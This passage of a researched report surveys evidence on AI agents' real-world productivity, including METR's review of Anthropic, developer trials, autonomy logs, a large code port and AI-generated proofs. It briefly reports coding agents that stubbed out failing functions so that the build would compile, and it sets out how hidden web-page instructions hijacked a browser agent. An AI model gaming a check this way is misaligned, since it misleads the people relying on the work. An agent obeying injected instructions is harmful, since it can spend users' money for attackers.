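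However, a change of two percentage points in the classifier's judgements would remove the apparent slowdown in the 80% row. If agents had completed 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, that month's 80% horizon would be under six minutes, and the horizon would have grown almost threefold. Establishing whether the slowdown is real requires success rates on tasks of a few minutes, measured by the same method over a longer period.

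The political commentator Richard Hanania is sympathetic to Naam's comparison. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he uses one of Naam's charts against a critic who had argued that METR's horizons, the ECI and a benchmark of research engineering all point to very short timelines. The critic's argument depends on growth on those benchmarks carrying over to real work. OpenAI's record suggests that much of that growth does carry over at 50% success, though less than the critic's argument requires and more than Naam's headline figures imply.

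### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An agent can speed up research without being dependable, because a researcher can discard its failures. Its effect on research therefore has to be studied separately from its success rate, and METR had an unusual opportunity to do so. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power, algorithms, staffing and unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access to models and the computing credit to run them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

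METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and the other internal evidence, METR judged that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

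METR's estimate is higher than the earlier figure of 1.7 in the model card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone also fit a different explanation, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models are evidence against that explanation, but outsiders can't test them.

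#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a central estimate of about 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the effects simply add up, a company moving at 1.9 times its old pace would have reached about 1.2 times without AI. METR calls the percentage very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

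Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, and that fully autonomous contributions would likely play a larger role soon. This is compatible with Naam's short horizons, because a researcher who directs several agents, rejects bad work early and reuses the good parts can gain a lot even if the agents often fail.

The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

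A large speed-up on some tasks can produce a much smaller speed-up for the whole job. If agents make 60% of a job 12 times as fast and leave the other 40% unchanged, the job takes 45% of the time it used to, a speed-up of 2.2 times. If agents did that 60% instantly, the speed-up would still be only 2.5 times. Staff could therefore honestly report a twelvefold speed-up when the overall acceleration is twofold, if they were thinking of the tasks they give to agents.

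METR had already criticised an Anthropic survey in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It found that the survey, which asked staff about the use of Anthropic's models, provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

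Counts of code are more objective but still difficult to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. As an illustration, if output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, because coding is only part of research, eight times the code gives twice the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about quality, since agents can easily produce long-winded code.

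An outside estimate made before Claude Mythos Preview was announced was lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Engineering is only part of research, so this implied a smaller effect on overall progress. If METR is right, either the effect of AI grew quickly over the following months or this estimate was too low.

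#### Redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did so extensively. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but the public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also refused a small number of data requests. METR admits that the public must rely on METR's own judgement more than would be ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

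The missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, describes considerable disagreement within the team and says that much of the redacted material allows several plausible interpretations. The report also does not appear to favour Anthropic, its host, since METR concluded that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

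METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too high. AECI consists of checkable tasks, and models may improve faster on these than on the rest of research. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Naam similarly argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with the leading developers.

OpenAI's figures partly support this objection. Its rate of 16.4 points a year is only 17% higher than Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the best models overall, although its researchers also use agents heavily. The comparison is rough, because the indexes and starting dates differ and METR compares Anthropic with its own past. But if heavy use of agents doubled progress at every developer, OpenAI's rate would probably be further above Epoch AI's figure. Either Anthropic benefits much more from agents than OpenAI does, or part of its 1.9 figure reflects a slow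 start.

### Spending and feedback loops

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, and they do not determine how much came from AI.

This account partly overlaps with METR's, although the two seem to contradict each other. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a developer can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and running agents. At October's prices, a median OpenAI researcher who used agents 250 days a year would use $600,000 worth of them. If that expense counts as an input, "spending" and "AI" describe the same cause. The remaining disagreement is over what would have happened if Anthropic had spent the same money on people and experiments instead, which neither analysis can measure.

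If the acceleration comes from a company's rising budgets, it will end when the budgets stop rising, but if it comes from better models improving their successors, it might continue by itself, which is the idea behind *recursive self-improvement*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced for METR in July 2026, models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain its own acceleration.

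Each new generation of models makes researchers more productive, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Progress speeds up only if productivity grows faster than the amount of research needed. Suppose a new generation raises research output by 50%. If its successor needs twice as much research, it will take a third longer to arrive, even though AI is helping more than ever. If the successor needs only 20% more research, it will arrive in four fifths of the time, and if the same pattern continues, each later generation will take less time than the one before.

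A doubled pace of progress fits either case, because it measures how much AI helps now, not how that help changes from one generation to the next. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding, because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

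## Trials, usage records and surveys in ordinary work

OpenAI and Anthropic develop agents, and their employees understand the technology and are free to use it heavily, so the two companies' records are a poor guide to other workplaces. Elsewhere, researchers have timed programmers with and without AI, measured how much software they produce, studied logs of agents at work and asked businesses what AI they have adopted. Most of this evidence comes from software development, because programmers took up agents early and every change to a program leaves a dated record.

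### METR's trials with experienced programmers

A randomised trial, in which chance decides when people may use a tool, is the strongest test of whether the tool saves time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one run at METR in the first half of 2025. The 16 participants worked on 246 tasks from established open-source projects, in which they had an average of five years' experience. For each task, chance decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut the time per task by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

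Agents have improved greatly since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The participants' mistake about their own speed still matters, because many claims about the benefits of agents come from users' impressions.

In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools, involving 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference, and METR regards both results as unreliable.

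The trial ran into difficulty because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those asked had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for three out of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other seven. It then saves 15% of the total time, but a developer who withholds those three tasks will appear to save nothing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people for work they found tedious. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and others ran several agents at once and struggled to say how long each task had taken.

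METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than it measured. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusts for the missing tasks and developers using assumptions that deliberately favour AI. It estimates a speed-up of 20%, compared with about 6% in the unadjusted data. If those assumptions are roughly right, the trial missed a useful gain in late 2025, but AI did not double developers' speed.

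In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more *value* they created with AI, which can differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to save many hours building an interactive dashboard that is worth little. The respondents, more than a third of them academics and PhD students, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher. Value is harder to judge than time, and participants in METR's first study couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower, so these answers are weak evidence about the size of the gain.

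### From written code to released software

Records of output don't depend on people's impressions or on their willingness to work without AI. But people don't get AI tools at random, so researchers have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program) per engineer.

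The company reached its goal after ten months. Developers active in a given month submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He and his colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among other developers there whose use of AI stayed the same. In their main estimate, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

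The exact figure is uncertain. Two statistical methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods wrongly attribute growth caused by AI to general changes over time. The company was also unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on how much its developers could use, so the researchers advise treating the results as an upper bound for other firms.

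In the study by He and colleagues, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, even though developers may split their work into smaller pull requests once a company rewards them. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The developers were producing more code, but these checks don't measure the code's value.

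In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gain further, through to the release of a new version that people can install. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes.

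| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Part of the steep drop at the top of the table probably reflects long-winded code, since 17 times as many lines don't necessarily represent 17 times as much work. Little of the gain disappears between commits and pull requests, since an agent working alone can prepare the entire pull request. Most of the remaining loss comes later, when people review the changes and decide whether to merge them and when a new version is ready.

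Demirer and colleagues describe these human stages as weak links. How much a weak link holds back the whole depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage, shows what that implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, with both starting at 1 and counting equally. Output is then

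Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ = −3

If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. On these assumptions, output could rise much more if agents' code needed less review, or if agents took over part of the review, than if they wrote even more code.

The count of releases may exaggerate the loss, because developers might put more into each release instead of releasing more often. But app marketplace figures also suggest that much of the extra code reaches few users. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. Either the extra apps are poor or people are slow to discover them, and the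 data don't show which. These figures exclude software that companies build for their own use.

Data from CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests new code, fit this pattern. O'Reilly reports that activity on the service rose by 59%, while the median team got 7% less code into its main version. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because a few very active teams may account for much of the 59% rise.

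#### What happened to code review

Demirer et al. infer the human bottleneck from the pattern of their results. He et al. could observe one form of it directly, because they had the company's review records. Pull requests there rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The extra work came mainly from volume. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed only 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

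The company coped by having people review less. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and human reviewers left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%. The company still merged 85% of its pull requests, down from 91%, so most of the additional code got through. Its output figures therefore rose partly because it relaxed human review, the kind of check that limits output in Demirer and colleagues' model.

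### How long agents work alone

Agents in daily use work in short stretches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of all turns by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted less than about 45 seconds. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest turns grew quickly. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled and many returned from holiday projects to office work.

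METR instead measures its horizons by how long tasks take people. If Claude worked ten times as fast as a person, for instance, 45 seconds of its work would correspond to seven and a half minutes of human work, and 45 minutes to seven and a half hours. The typical turn would still be far shorter than the nearly five hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per request, such as reading a file or running a command. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. Both studies' figures for Claude Code cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic says that other use makes up a substantial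 share of activity, and the typical unattended run may be much longer.

People supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. New users let it work without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble. This is closer to the spot checks a dependable agent would allow, but stepping in once every eleven turns is still close supervision.

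Business agents outside programming have tighter limits. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. One such agent, which prepares requests for insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and decides only how to carry out each task.

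Most of the builders chose these limits to make their agents more reliable. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate results, 74% had people check them. The survey ran from July to October 2025 and reached respondents largely through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, so the percentages are neither current nor representative. The survey does show that a system that works alone for only a few steps can serve many thousands of people a day, as some of these did.

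The products on sale often permit more independence than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public information up to the end of 2025 to document 30 widely used agents and grade them on Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. At level 5, the user only observes. Ordinary chat assistants were at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents reached levels 4 and 5, as did some business agents that start work by themselves when an email arrives or a database changes. Programming agents usually ask before editing files or running commands, while browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. The index did not test the agents or record how long they run, so its levels describe what the products allow rather than what customers let them do.

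### Purchases by agents

Spending a person's money is one of the most advertised uses of agents, but it has been measured less than most others. Seven of the 30 agents in the index are marketed for website tasks such as filling in forms, ordering goods and making bookings. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent can fill a shopping basket but needs the user's approval at checkout. Staufer and colleagues report that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, proceeds by itself once someone has given it a task.

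In a sample of nearly a million logged actions by customers' agents, Anthropic found a few that made restaurant reservations and a few that traded cryptocurrency with little human direction. It couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated. E-commerce as a whole made up no more than a few per cent of the actions.

Shops may not be able to count agents' purchases either. Six of the 30 agents imitate human web traffic, and 21 have no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI by default. Amazon has already threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. A shop that can't recognise agents also can't set rules for them or plan how to handle their mistaken orders.

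Requiring approval at checkout protects users from attacks as well as from an agent's mistakes. In 2025 security researchers showed that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet carry out commands its user had never given, an attack called *prompt injection*. An agent with a saved payment card and no approval step could then spend the user's money on an attacker's behalf. Supervised purchasing is already a product feature, but neither Staufer and colleagues nor Anthropic measured how often agents buy the right item at the right price, so there is no basis for calling the feature dependable.

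### What adoption surveys count

Surveys of companies give a quicker but much less precise picture. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey reports that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures don't show how many firms profit from agents, since a firm can earn money from other kinds of AI without scaling agents, or scale agents without earning anything from them.

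The US Census Bureau's figures are lower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reports that the share of American businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. These figures cover AI of any kind, including plain chatbots, so the share using agents must be lower still. They are consistent with McKinsey's 40%, which is for very large firms, because most American businesses are small.

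The wording of the question can change the answer as much as the choice of firms. Staufer and colleagues cite McKinsey's previous survey, from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were "at least experimenting" with agents. McKinsey's figure for large firms "scaling" agents that year was 27%. "Scaling" could itself describe a company where one department is extending a single agent to more staff or one where most employees use agents every day.

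The word "agent" is used just as loosely. One public directory lists more than 600 products as agentic. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept only 30. They required an agent to make at least three tool calls by itself and to work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, and they also dropped some products for other reasons, such as being limited to a single field. Among Pan and colleagues' 20 teams, 16 prescribed the sequence of tasks, so their systems fell between an agent and the conventional automation that businesses have used for decades. If the same proportion held at the large firms McKinsey surveyed, and each had one system, the share scaling agents that plan their own work would be 8%, not 40%. This is only an illustration, but it shows how much a survey can overstate the spread of more independent agents.

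A firm also counts as an adopter whether agents do 1% of its work or half of it. Usage logs give a better picture of which kinds of work agents do. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Programming takes many small actions, which inflates its share, and the sample covers only Anthropic's customers. Still, agents had evidently become part of ordinary work in software engineering well before they had in most other occupations.

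### Limits of ability and delays in adoption

If agents do less at work than in tests, they may be unable to do the work, or people may not yet have let them. One way to tell which is to ask whether a better model would remove the obstacle. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't use an accounts system that nobody had given it access to.

In Anthropic's classification of why Claude Code stops, Claude lacked credentials or access in 12% of cases and requested approval before acting in 11%. Greater ability alone would not remove these stops, which make up about a quarter of the total. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which could reflect either uncertainty or politeness. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to correct it or supply missing technical context. The percentages are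 approximate because Claude sorted the cases, and they exclude companies that never gave an agent access.

The same problem affects the views of people who build agents. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% named technical performance, including reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. These figures may understate how often compliance and governance hold agents back, because the respondents had already got a system into use or into a pilot. The survey would have missed projects that a legal department had stopped.

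#### Old software

Older software can limit both what agents are allowed to do and how much they help. Five of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams had to restrict what their agent did, or where they used it, because of older systems with existing security and compliance rules. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12%, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. The company didn't limit AI use in either group, so restrictions probably don't explain the difference. Older code may be harder for agents to work with, or newer projects may benefit from more modern technology, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

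#### Liability

Unclear responsibility for errors is another obstacle that better models would only partly remove. Staufer and colleagues point out that when a business builds an agent on someone else's platform, neither side can fully see what the other has contributed. The platform's owner doesn't know every way the customer will use the agent, and the customer can't inspect the model. If the agent then sends a client the wrong figures, it may be hard to establish who was at fault. Buyers also have little evidence for judging an agent's safety beforehand, because 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. This plausibly makes cautious firms wait, but neither study counted the projects that liability had delayed or stopped.

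#### Skill and habit

Some of the delay comes from users. In Anthropic's sessions, people whom its classifier rated as novices at the task succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time. For those rated intermediate or better, the figure was 28% to 33%, even after adjusting for the type and value of the task. Knowledge of the subject was the expertise that mattered, and people in other professions did nearly as well as programmers when they wrote code. Staff who know their field may therefore not need to learn programming first, but they still need practice with the agent. At He and colleagues' company, the gain grew from about 1.5 times after three months of use to about twice after nine. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models, which arrived during the same period.

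Anthropic argues that people already give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Its evidence is that Claude Code's longest turns lengthened smoothly rather than jumping whenever a new model appeared. One would expect jumps if ability were the only limit. Growing trust is a reasonable explanation for the smooth growth. Anthropic also compares these turns with METR's five-hour horizon, but that is weaker support, because the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length. A user who wants the job done correctly has good reason to step in much earlier. The company also sells the agent, and would benefit if customers let it do more.

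A direct test would be to reduce human checking and see whether errors increase. The company in He and colleagues' study came close to this when it let the share of pull requests that people reviewed fall by 21 percentage points. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps some of the earlier reviews were unnecessary, or the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. But these measures miss security holes, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and some of that damage might not appear until well after April 2026, when the records end.

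## Case reports of long projects and work without supervision

Most agents in ordinary use run for a few minutes before a person steps in, but some have spent days or weeks on one project. The evidence about these longer projects comes from case reports, each covering one or a few projects.

One success shows that a task is possible for agents, but not how often they succeed, because people rarely publish the failures. If a developer gives its agents 1,000 unsolved problems and they have a 1% chance of solving each, it can expect about ten solutions, and anyone who hears only about those ten will overestimate the agents. A single failure doesn't prove that agents can't do a task, since a newer model or a better harness might have succeeded.

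Case reports can cover work that benchmarks leave out. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes an experiment in which the research group CRUX asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, completing steps that coding benchmarks don't test, such as signing the app. CRUX regards such experiments as early warnings of abilities that are still expensive but may soon be widespread.

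### The port of Bun

Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript software, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He wanted the change because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash.

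Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 ran at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, so that the first agent's reasoning would not sway them.

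Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days. When he found a fault, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. About two minutes into the first full run, agents began issuing commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work, and he had to forbid those commands. Later he asked for code that would compile, and the agents replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. A new instruction to the reviewers stopped this within hours. Without his interventions, the agents might have produced a program that compiled but did very little.

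Sumner merged the new version once it had passed Bun's entire test suite on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. The suite has more than 60,000 tests on Linux. The port is still known to have broken 19 things that worked before, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code, and the team has since fixed them. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port.

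This is his own account, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Willison found some outside confirmation when he searched the Claude Code program on his own computer. It contained the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun, so Anthropic is evidently shipping the new version to its customers. The search doesn't show how many bugs remain, but serious ones would have been hard to hide from so many users.

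The port resembled METR's thousand one-hour problems more than one enormous task, because the average file had 370 lines and the agents could translate most files separately. It therefore does not mean that agents have a time horizon of three engineer-years. The old program also specified exactly what the new one should do, and the compiler and tests checked every attempt automatically. Under those conditions, agents can finish a very large project even if they often fail at individual parts. Few projects outside software come with such a complete specification.

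### Project Vend

An agent running a shop has no test suite to check its work against, and customers may try to cheat it. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the store as a mini-fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

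In the second phase, Claudius had stronger models and software for tracking customers, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Its staff kept changing the system, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from the staff's redesign of the shop. The profit figures are Anthropic's own and combine all the locations.

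The Decoder also reports that Claudius remained easy to manipulate and ran into legal problems. According to Mia Sato of The Verge, staff at the Wall Street Journal persuaded it to give away almost everything for free, and it ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish and tried to order stun guns. Anthropic replied that the test was meant to find such weaknesses. The episode suggests that the profits elsewhere depended partly on customers not trying very hard to exploit the agent. An agent trading with the public would have to deal with customers who try harder, and just one of them can cost a small shop more than it earns in weeks.

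### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

The most impressive cases come from mathematics. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic announced AI-generated solutions to some of the field's best-known problems. Most came with a proof in *Lean*, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of an argument follows from earlier ones.

A valid Lean proof may still prove the wrong thing if whoever wrote the code stated the problem incorrectly. People therefore have to check the statement, even when nobody can read the proof. The table shows the status in late November, or the latest status reported before then.

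| Result | Announced | Outside check | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem: the equations of fluid motion can break down | OpenAI, 8 September | A Cambridge-led team thinks the Lean code does solve the problem | The written paper doesn't match the code |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis: disproof of an assumed limit on how fast algorithms can be | OpenAI, 26 October | Lean proof published; outside experts asked to verify it | Their verdict |
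| Kakeya conjecture, in any number of dimensions | OpenAI, 26 October | None reported by early November | Experts' examination of the published output |
| Yang–Mills theory: its mathematical existence | OpenAI, 26 October | Five physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November | The written proof is unpublished, and half of the official problem is unsolved |
| Riemann Hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | Levent Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | Lean's user communities certified both statement and proof | A proof that people can follow |

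The last of these has been checked most thoroughly. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code without a conventional paper. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof on four grounds. The hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and experts had vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in the library. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

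By contrast, mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months ago, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A computer checked a far longer argument in a day because the check did not require understanding the argument.

Computer-checked proofs that people don't fully understand have caused trouble in other projects. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the paper published with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists who examined the Yang–Mills result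 checked that its roughly one million lines of Lean code addressed the right question, but don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. They approved only the proof that the theory exists. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, remains open, and the physicist Edward Witten, who helped formulate the problem, guesses that a solution is far off.

#### How much of the work was the AI's

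How much the humans contributed is harder to establish than whether the proofs are correct. Alpöge, a number theorist, steered the research towards a promising approach, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Their work together produced more than 250,000 pages. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal AI system. Mathematicians circulated rumours about that proof's origins before the announcement, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026).

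OpenAI released 706 results at once in October, but outsiders also cannot calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems its models attempted. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, an advisory panel that OpenAI set up has recommended that AI companies publish how they select tasks. The panel also recommended Lean proofs and funding for experts to analyse the results.

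In mathematics, though, a low success rate does less harm than in most work. If Lean rejects the 99 failed proofs out of 100, nobody needs to read them, and the remaining proof is as good as one from an agent that never fails. Agents have therefore shown that they can produce original research that specialists accept as correct, at least in mathematics, even though they are still not dependable. A specialist was involved in the most famous case.

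### Two research questions without an automatic check

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for AI research. The team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives differ in character from its training data. The agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' writers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

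Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. People intervened three times: to fix a fault in the harness, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable draft.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

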